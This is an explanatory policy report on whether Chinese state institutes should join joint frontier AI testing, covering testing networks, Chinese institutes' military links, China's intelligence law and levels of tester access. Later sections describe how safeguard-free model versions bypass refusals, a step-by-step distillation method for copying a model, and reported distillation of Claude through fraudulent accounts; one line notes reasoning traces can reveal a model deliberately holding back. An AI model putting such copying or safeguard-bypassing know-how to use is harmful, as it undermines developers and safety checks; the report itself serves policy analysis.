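# Security objections to including Chinese state bodies in joint frontier AI testing

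## What joint testing is and which governments take part

Joint testing of frontier AI means that two or more government institutes test the same AI model, or use the same tests, and compare what they find. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments began to set up institutes for this work in 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these institutes, but China does not. One security argument for keeping China out is that a Chinese state institute might learn something from the tests that would help China's armed forces or its AI industry.

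The two institutes that matter most here are those that Britain and the United States launched around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British one, originally the AI Safety Institute, is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

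CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account of a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there.

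Its mandate partly concerns rivalry with other countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also lists assessing "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in them, and working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A NIST (2026) presentation from March lists tracking US-China competition as one of the centre's focus areas. CAISSI has therefore tested Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It didn't need Chinese cooperation to test GLM-5.2 because the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and use them to run or alter it.

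### Testing one company's model before release

The most sensitive work involves a single developer and one or two institutes. The developer grants pre-deployment access, which lets the institutes use a model before its release. The institutes then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can help someone cause serious harm, such as through cyberattacks or weapons. A poor prompt can make a strong model look weak, so testers also work on elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and tuning to get the model to perform as well as it can.

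The test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 shows how joint testing works. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined the model's capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the model, and later published a technical report. According to NIST, they had followed a similar process a few weeks earlier with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during a limited period of access. This is joint testing in its fullest sense, with two governments examining the same unreleased model, and it relied on substantial prior agreement. The US and UK had signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes in April 2024. When US AISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, NIST announced that the institute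 would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with UK AISI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

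UK AISI has had similar material. CyberScoop reported that while UK AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the company's safety monitoring models. Anthropic let both institutes probe the classifier system it uses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access "at various stages of model development". UK AISI confirms that the two firms supplied non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Testers with this access learn what a model can do, how its safeguards work and where they fail.

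The developer sees the findings early, partly so that it can fix problems before release. Other government bodies may see them too. The public sees what the institute chooses to publish, which in the United States has lately been very little. According to ABC News, CAISSI stopped issuing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

Joint testing depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic gave American organisations pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model but withheld it from UK AISI for the first time, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Not every American developer had excluded the institute, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests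 for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If an American developer can withhold a model from Washington's closest testing partner, a diplomatic decision to admit a Chinese institute would not by itself give that institute access to any unreleased American model.

### The network and what it has tested

The international network is a looser arrangement. It goes back to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. The statement set no firm programme. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the four kinds of joint work that the statement suggested: coordinating research, sharing resources and information, developing best practices, and exchanging or jointly building model evaluations. The network's members, which first met in San Francisco that November, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,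 Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then it had published three joint exercises. Most of their tests came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

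| Published | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B (open-weight) | Three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (both open-weight) | Existing safety benchmarks in ten languages; one public and one internal French cybersecurity benchmark | Singapore and UK, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan |
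| July 2025 | Six unnamed models, two closed-weight and four open | Public benchmarks for AI agents, plus ten new Kenyan tasks on fraud | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

The institutes used the models in these exercises to practise measurement. In the first exercise, three institutes put the same school mathematics problems to the same model, and Singapore initially measured a score of 89.9%, against 96.4% for the Americans. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had differed in how they extracted answers from the model's text and in how much text they allowed it to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the American team had spent extra time on its prompts and measured a score of 82.7, nearly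 ten points above the British result for an identical model, which shows that skill in elicitation changes what a government believes a model can do.

The second exercise found that automated graders and human reviewers disagreed in several languages, including Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also describes the only clear case of members sharing a non-public test. France supplied its internal cybersecurity benchmark, and Britain ran it on Mistral Large, using 13,000 prompts with ten attempts at each.

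The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Its findings were published at a network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The lessons were again practical. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants report that the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in roughly 23% and 28% of cases. They also found that faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

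The first two exercises certainly used public models. Anyone in Beijing could have downloaded Llama, Mistral Large or Gemma and repeated the work. The third is a little less certain because the participants withheld the names. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two closed-weight models only by size, type of access and what their developers state about languages. Nothing in that description suggests an unreleased system, and the stated aim was to improve methods, with model capabilities secondary.

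The strongest form of the security objection, that a Chinese institute would gain access to an unreleased American model, therefore concerns a kind of sharing that the network itself does not practise. Before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised against pre-deployment access at network level, even for existing members. It argued that the material was too sensitive to share among ten institutes with uneven cybersecurity, and that companies would prefer to choose their own testers. The network also had no way to make a company comply.

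Membership in the network does not guarantee that a country will run even the public models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies every member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any exercise. Both contributed translation, annotation and analysis, and Kenya also contributed new tasks. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the study found no published exercise after that one. A member's role can therefore range from designing the tests to checking translations.

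### Exchanging methods

Institutes also share knowledge about how to test, without testing a model together. In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, logging and debugging, and improving elicitation step by step. The guide is public and meant for outside evaluators, which by default includes Chinese ones. CAISI also works openly on testing methods, and NIST has invited public comment until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, the extra help that an AI system gives a person with a task.

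Evaluators keep some of the know-how private. The Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but also for "selective disclosure", which means withholding datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks and the details of successful jailbreaks. Leaks of this material could help attackers, and a developer might spoil the test by training a model on the questions. For national security evaluations, Adan, Guest and Araujo would go further and share even the methods only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They consider it very low-risk to share evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident, and views on which models to test and for what.

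### China's place outside the network

This work began at the 2023 Bletchley summit, to which China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Some US officials reportedly opposed China's inclusion, according to Elmgren and Guest in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The British hosts admitted the Chinese government to only some of the meetings. Chinese representatives also attended the 2024 Seoul summit but did not sign the statement that led to the network.

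Elmgren and Guest report that China was not invited to the San Francisco meeting. They doubt that the missing signature explains this, since Kenya had not signed either and was invited. The lack of a national institute also cannot have been decisive, because Kenya and Australia had none at the time. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had said in September 2024 that officials were still working out who might come "in terms of scientists", which left room for individual Chinese researchers. China had its own reasons to hesitate. Beijing and Shanghai each had a local body with national ambitions, and founding an institute on a Western model would have been embarrassing if the Western group had then refused to admit it.

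China has since acquired a counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but the network's membership has stayed the same. The December 2025 announcement of the network's new name and UK AISI's account of the 2026 Seoul meeting both list the original ten members, and neither mentions an invitation to China. Contact outside the network has been possible throughout, and UK AISI met with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in October 2024.

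### The objection as an argument

The case for exclusion often comes as a single thought, that one does not show secrets to a rival. It has four premises, and they need separate support:

1. Joint testing would reveal to a Chinese state body something that China does not already have, whether through access to a model, through test methods or through findings about risks.
2. That body would pass the material on to the military, the intelligence services or Chinese AI developers, by choice or because the state required it.
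3. In their hands the material would help China's military or close part of the gap in AI capability.
4. The resulting loss would be greater than the gain in safety from having China take part.

If all four premises hold, governments should keep Chinese state bodies out. But the first three have to hold for the same piece of material. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed clearly satisfies the first premise, while Llama-3.1's score on school mathematics does not, however close the institute receiving it is to the army. France's internal benchmark and an unpublished finding about a model's weak points fall in between, and the argument needs the most care with material like this.

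The premises are also matters of degree. If there is an even chance that a shared item reveals something new, and an even chance that the recipient then passes it on, the expected loss is a quarter of what it would be if both were certain. A quarter of a very large military loss may still outweigh a modest gain in safety. Deciding whether it does requires estimates of both the loss and the gain, not just proof that a leak is possible.

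The objection is easier to find in official conduct than in a detailed written argument. There was reported resistance to China's presence at Bletchley. At the US-China meeting on AI in May 2024, the American side raised concerns about Chinese misuse of the technology, according to the White House. CAISI's mandate also refers to adversaries. These positions imply the second and third premises but include no argument for them.

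Adan, Guest and Araujo state the first premise more fully, though they do not accept the conclusion. They grant that institutes may want to withhold anything a rival could use to build more powerful systems, such as model architecture and elicitation techniques. But they propose a limited role for China. It could be an associate member without a vote, or individual Chinese scientists and institutions could join as observers, perhaps in working groups with a fixed end date so that a failed collaboration would end automatically. Their candidates include the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry. Elmgren and Guest suggest that American or British testers could usefully talk to the same two bodies about how to measure whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons.

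Neither pair of proposals would give a Chinese state body pre-deployment access to an American model. Critics and supporters of exclusion are closer on that point than the debate suggests. They disagree over sharing test methods and results, and over working contact between specialists. In those areas, the first premise is much harder to establish and the possible gain in safety is easier to see.

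## Chinese state institutes and their links to the military and intelligence services

China has no single counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. A foreign government that wanted to test AI models with China would have to choose among several institutes with different funders, supervisors and military connections. The objection's second premise, that a Chinese state body would pass on whatever it received, could therefore be true of one institute and doubtful for another.

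### The candidate institutes

The official counterpart is CnAISDA, which debuted around the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and industry. The other six are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

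In late 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no separate budget and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, though the state supervises every member. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. CnAISDA does no testing itself, although several of its members do, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). It was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door session in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). It may not remain the main channel. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework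 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a planned World AI Cooperation Organization will take over that role.

Anything a foreign institute gave to CnAISDA would in practice go to its members, of which CCID has the most explicit military connection. Singer and colleagues report that one arm of CCID works in the military industry, where it offers testing services and helps to develop and convert products of "military-civilian innovation". CCID's membership surprised them because it has little to do with AI, and they suggest that it may be there to coordinate or to speak for industry. A document circulated to all eight members would still reach an organisation that serves the defence industry.

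Tsinghua is CnAISDA's hub and supplies its address and telephone number. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* rates the university "very high risk", citing its defence research and alleged involvement in cyberattacks. But a rating for a whole university is weak evidence about any one institute within it. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is not a CnAISDA member, a national laboratory in the materials science school took part in hypersonic weapons research, according to Kharon. That finding is a much stronger reason for caution about the laboratory than for avoiding the university's AI ethicists.

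#### CAICT

CAICT is the closest thing China has to an established government tester. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), and runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. The platform checks a model's outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. Companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies and universities, so it has regular contact with the developers that might benefit from foreign test material.

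The military case against CAICT rests mainly on its ministry, MIIT, which oversees the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, the defence-industry regulator. The US government treats a link to either body as significant. The Pentagon's June 2026 update to its list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, was the first lasting version to give a reason for each entry. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the reasons include ownership by, or affiliation with, bodies such as MIIT, the defence-industry regulator and the army. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the Pentagon counted some companies as contributors to military-civil fusion because of such affiliations.

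By that reasoning CAICT, which sits inside the ministry, would look worse than many of the companies on the list. But the test is broad, and the June additions include carmakers, battery firms and e-commerce companies. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", in a statement quoted in WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy. CAICT's affiliation shows only that the ministry could pass information from it to a defence body.

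#### Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI

Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support China's AI industry. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and published SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing frontier risks, with results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the lab used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, for this work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommends the lab as a partner for evaluations and reports no military tie comparable to those of other state laboratories. It cautions, however, that its recommendations are not blanket approval.

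The lab also builds AI models, as does BAAI. If either received useful details about an American model, a Chinese developer would already have them, without anyone passing them on or using distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The commercial half of the second premise is therefore easier to establish for these two institutes than the military half.

The clearest official accusation is against the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI, which develops large models, runs a testing platform called FlagEval and hosts one of China's leading AI conferences. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send it any item covered by US export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's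 *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of seeking American items to support China's military modernisation. It adds that "these entities" developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

This is stronger evidence than an affiliation because it alleges particular conduct. But the rule accuses two organisations jointly without specifying which built the models and which the chips, and it names no project, customer or date. An interagency committee can list an organisation by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee may have had classified evidence, but it has made only its conclusion public.

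BAAI called its inclusion on the US Entity List "without any factual basis" and described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI also said its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. Its state funding makes the word "private" misleading. Publicly accessible research also only partly answers the security concern, because an army can use it, and an institute that publishes most of its work can still do some work for the army.

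AI Frontiers notes that non-commercial contact remains lawful under the listing, but that the boundaries are unclear on a technical subject such as AI, which is bound to discourage people from talking. The Wire China (2025) likewise expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. Any American plan to share material with all of CnAISDA would have to account for the listing of one of its members.

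#### The testing bodies of 2026

China added to its testing capacity in 2026 but did not create a single national institute for frontier AI. In March the Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center opened (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). In May the national computer emergency response team announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing, guided by several agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). In July the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. It will cover 31 risks, including data leaks and jailbreaks (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark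 as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

These bodies are closer to government regulators than Shanghai AI Lab is. That would make them more authoritative partners, but it also gives ministries easier access to their work. The July benchmark is partly meant to check compliance and will cover content safety and "value alignment" as well as privacy and robustness. In China, such tests often cover political limits on what a model may say. FlagEval, for instance, checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP". A foreign institute's methods for making a model produce forbidden content could therefore also help Chinese censors.

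| Body | Function | Supervisor or main funder | Military connection | Known Entity List entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad; does no testing | No formal place in government; has state backing | Through members, especially CCID and Tsinghua | BAAI only, among the institutes described here |
| CAICT | Tests models; advises MIIT; runs an industry alliance | MIIT | Through its ministry, which oversees the defence-industry regulator | None |
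| Shanghai AI Lab | Develops and tests models | State funding | None specifically identified by *Chinese AISI Counterparts* | None |
| BAAI | Develops and tests models; convenes researchers | Beijing city government and science ministry | US government alleges defence work | Yes, since March 2025 |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Building a safety benchmark | MIIT | Through its ministry | None |

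### Whether the law compels an institute to share

Critics of cooperation with China often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask government bodies, organisations and citizens for the help they need. Article 28 sets penalties, including up to 15 days' detention, for obstructing that work. An institute that received such a request would thus be legally required to help and to keep the request secret from its foreign partner.

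The law also sets limits. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 27 allows people to report abuses of power to higher authorities. But the law sets out no procedure for challenging a request before an independent court, the protection a foreign partner would look for.

Scholars and lawyers disagree about how much the wording of China's National Intelligence Law adds to the state's powers. Murray Scot Tanner, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), argued that it moved legal duties "from defense to offense", because earlier security laws had mainly obliged people to help protect the state, whereas this one could oblige them to help gather intelligence. In a 2018 declaration for Huawei, the telecoms company, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese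 law did not empower the authorities to make an equipment maker plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the declaration missed the practical question of whether a Chinese company could refuse the party-state, whatever the statute said. Jeremy Daum, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), considers the law's text less sweeping than its reputation, but doubts that the text determines the authorities' power.

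Clarke and Daum's point about practical power applies even more strongly to state institutes than to Huawei. MIIT would hardly need Article 14 to get a report from CAICT, its own think tank. It could ask for the report as routine business and then give it to another ministry. Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI depend on public money. The intelligence law may therefore matter less for these institutes than the budgets and appointments that already tie them to the state.

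Chinese officials reject the suspicion that Beijing would make its companies spy. Asked about this in March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang said that it was not consistent with Chinese law, and that China had not done it and would not do it. His answer was about companies rather than state institutes, and it is hard to check from outside because the intelligence law requires those who help with intelligence work to keep it secret.

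A legal power can exist without being used, and no publicly documented case shows an intelligence agency obtaining joint-testing material from one of these institutes. This is weak evidence that the power goes unused, however, because foreign governments have given the institutes little that an intelligence officer would want. A cautious government should assume that the Chinese state can get whatever an institute holds, and consider whether the state would want a particular item. An intelligence agency is unlikely to want a definition of an AI incident, but it might want a working method for breaking a model's safeguards.

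The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers and urged closer coordination among government departments, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen proposed a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. He accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI tools to collect Chinese data, and said that China opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers" and wanted open sharing of technological achievements. Chen did not say which body would run the platform. If the platform drew on the institutes' test results, the security services could receive them regularly without making individual requests under the intelligence law.

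In 2017 Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, identified the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which tests the security of software and other technology products, as part of the Ministry of State Security. If the Chinese government named the centre as a partner for joint AI testing, any material shared with it would go directly to an intelligence service. The centre isn't a member of CnAISDA, and a foreign government could make the centre's exclusion a condition of any cooperation.

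### How technology reaches the army

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and facilities between civilian and military institutions. Studies of how the army acquires AI describe a laborious process, although some accounts of the policy imply that everything the civilian side knows passes easily to the army.

One way China's military obtains civilian technology is by scouting for it. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has a science and technology arm that set up rapid response groups in 2018. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, these groups look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users, and they have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Open records suggest that they have kept working despite recent purges in the military. The military would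 not need these groups if civilian bodies automatically passed on all their technology. But because the groups seek out technology themselves, a state institute's work could reach the military even if the institute never offered it.

The army also buys AI and publishes some of the contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. The buyers were army units and state-owned defence companies. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers they identified, about 8%, were under American export controls or sanctions at the time. Most of the suppliers were private companies.

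A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes with defence ties were still among the leading winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were firms that declared no state ownership. Many of these firms were young. Military-civil fusion had evidently widened the army's choice of suppliers.

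The procurement records partly support the objection. They show that the army buys civilian AI from organisations with no obvious military profile, so an institute's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence that it has no military customers. Published contracts also leave out classified purchases and informal help. However, the contracts record sales, and do not measure how often civilian research institutes give the army something they received from a foreign partner.

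Test material also differs from the products in those contracts. An army that buys a drone-control system needs a supplier to build, adapt and maintain it, whereas a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can be emailed and needs no maintenance. The army's effort to scout and buy technology is therefore little reassurance about documents, although it does suggest that most documents would be of little use until someone turned them into a working system.

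### Choosing between institutes

Chinese state institutes differ in how closely they are tied to the military, so the choice of partner matters. Peng Cheng Lab, a state laboratory, supplies computing power and has helped to train large Chinese models. Its researchers have worked on AI safety, and its director has spoken about severe risks from AI. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged the lab less suitable for international work because of its close links to the military, citing Dakota Cary's 2022 study of Chinese cyber ranges, which are facilities for practising cyberattack and defence. The report also advised against partnering with the Cyberspace Administration because of its central role in censorship, especially where cooperation might spread technology or information with both civilian and military uses.

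Some Chinese bodies have closer links to the army than others. Choosing a partner with weaker links reduces the risk of a direct transfer but doesn't eliminate it. CCID and BAAI belong to CnAISDA, as do CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, and senior figures in the network also advise government. Xue Lan, for example, leads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A foreign partner that gives a document to one institute can't control who asks that institute for a copy.

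The Chinese system is also more fragmented than the objection implies. Asia Society finds authority over AI divided among the internet regulator, industrial planners, diplomats, police, state security and the army, with no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. China's technical institutes do not appear to have the links to security agencies they would need to test models under classified conditions, as their American counterpart can. Rival ministries may also be slow to share what they have. This fragmentation makes an accidental or routine transfer less likely, but it offers little protection against a deliberate demand from China's leadership. It may not last either, since Asia Society expects that a US-China dialogue could push Beijing to concentrate testing in fewer, more powerful institutes, and would welcome that change. Such an institute would be a more capable partner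 but would probably have closer ties to the security agencies.

### The same question about Western testers

Western testing bodies also work with their own security services, and do so more openly than the Chinese institutes. The American testing centre does this under its mandate. When Britain renamed its institute, UK AISI, in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. A US executive order of June 2026 asked developers for up to 30 days of access to models before release so that national security agencies could assess their cyber capabilities.

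A Chinese official could reasonably object to a rule that disqualified only China's institutes for having military or intelligence ties. If applied to everyone, the rule would also stop the United States and Britain from testing together, which they do because they are allies that already exchange intelligence. The case for excluding China therefore has to rest on rivalry and on what the particular material shared in testing could do.

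The comparison is less reassuring about where shared material would go. American testers bring in the security agencies because some findings about cyberattacks and weapons are useful to those agencies, and Chinese testers with similar findings would have the same reason to bring in theirs. Chinese institutes would also have reason to worry about anything they gave to the American centre. Asia Society warns that Washington's close cooperation with AI companies may reinforce Beijing's belief that American labs are becoming part of the national security state. It adds that when Chinese researchers say they need access to a system to assess its safety, Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology.

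## What a tester could learn or copy from an unreleased model

How much a Chinese institute could take from an unreleased American model depends on the kind of access it had. Access can range from sending questions and reading the answers to holding a complete copy of the model. Safety testers have a legitimate use for each of the several levels in between.

### The levels of access

With the shallowest level of access, the tester sends queries through an interface and receives answers. Many dangerous-capability evaluations need little more, because they consist of giving the model tasks and marking the results. A hostile tester could keep the answers as training data for another model, and could learn which tasks the model does well, which requests it refuses and which wordings get past a refusal. The tester would not see the weights, source code or network design.

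A tester could get more from a version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public and Mythos only to a limited group of organisations. Removing safeguards lets evaluators get past refusals, but it would also let a hostile tester obtain dangerous answers, such as working attack code, without having to find a jailbreak.

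Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. Testers want the full text because it can show whether a model that failed a task lacked the skill, met a broken tool or deliberately held back. The reasoning is often more useful than the answer to anyone trying to copy the model, because it shows a method that carries over to new problems. A tester who could read the original reasoning would not need to reconstruct it with prompts like those described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step.

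Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A developer can offer this without handing over the weights by letting the tester upload examples and using its own servers to adjust a separate copy of the model. Testers use fine-tuning to check whether a little retraining removes the safeguards or brings out abilities that prompting missed. A hostile tester could train the copy as a specialist in, say, attacking one type of industrial software, and use it for as long as the access lasted. Having to show the developer its training examples would discourage a hostile tester from doing this.

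A deeper level of access exposes the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. Researchers study these numbers for signs of knowledge or deception that the answers don't reveal. A tester can also use them to learn parts of the architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. They can make copying more efficient too, because a second model can be trained to match the first one's internal activity as well as its words.

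The last level of access is the weights. Whoever holds them can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and make more copies unobserved, and the developer can't switch any of those copies off. Testers could also run every kind of test without showing the developer their questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail what they gave the British and American institutes before release, without mentioning weights. If the closest allies have tested without them, a Chinese institute could hardly claim to need them.

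### How distillation works

Stealing weights is one way to copy a model. Distillation needs only the answers, so it is possible even at the shallowest level of access. It usually goes as follows:

1. The copier chooses a skill, such as programming, and prepares thousands of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning it can get.
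3. It throws out the poor answers. It may also look for sabotage, since developers can deliberately weaken the answers they give to suspected copiers.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text piece by piece. This adjusts the student's weights so that it tends to answer as the teacher would, including on questions outside the original set.
5. It may then give the student new tasks and have the teacher grade the attempts. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

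The student model learns to imitate the teacher in the areas the copier chose, but it has its own weights and may remain weak in areas the copier didn't ask about. The student must already be a capable model, and the copier needs computing power to train it. Anthropic argues for this reason that limits on advanced chips also limit distillation. AI companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute between Washington and Beijing is about companies that distil other companies' models.

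### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

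| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
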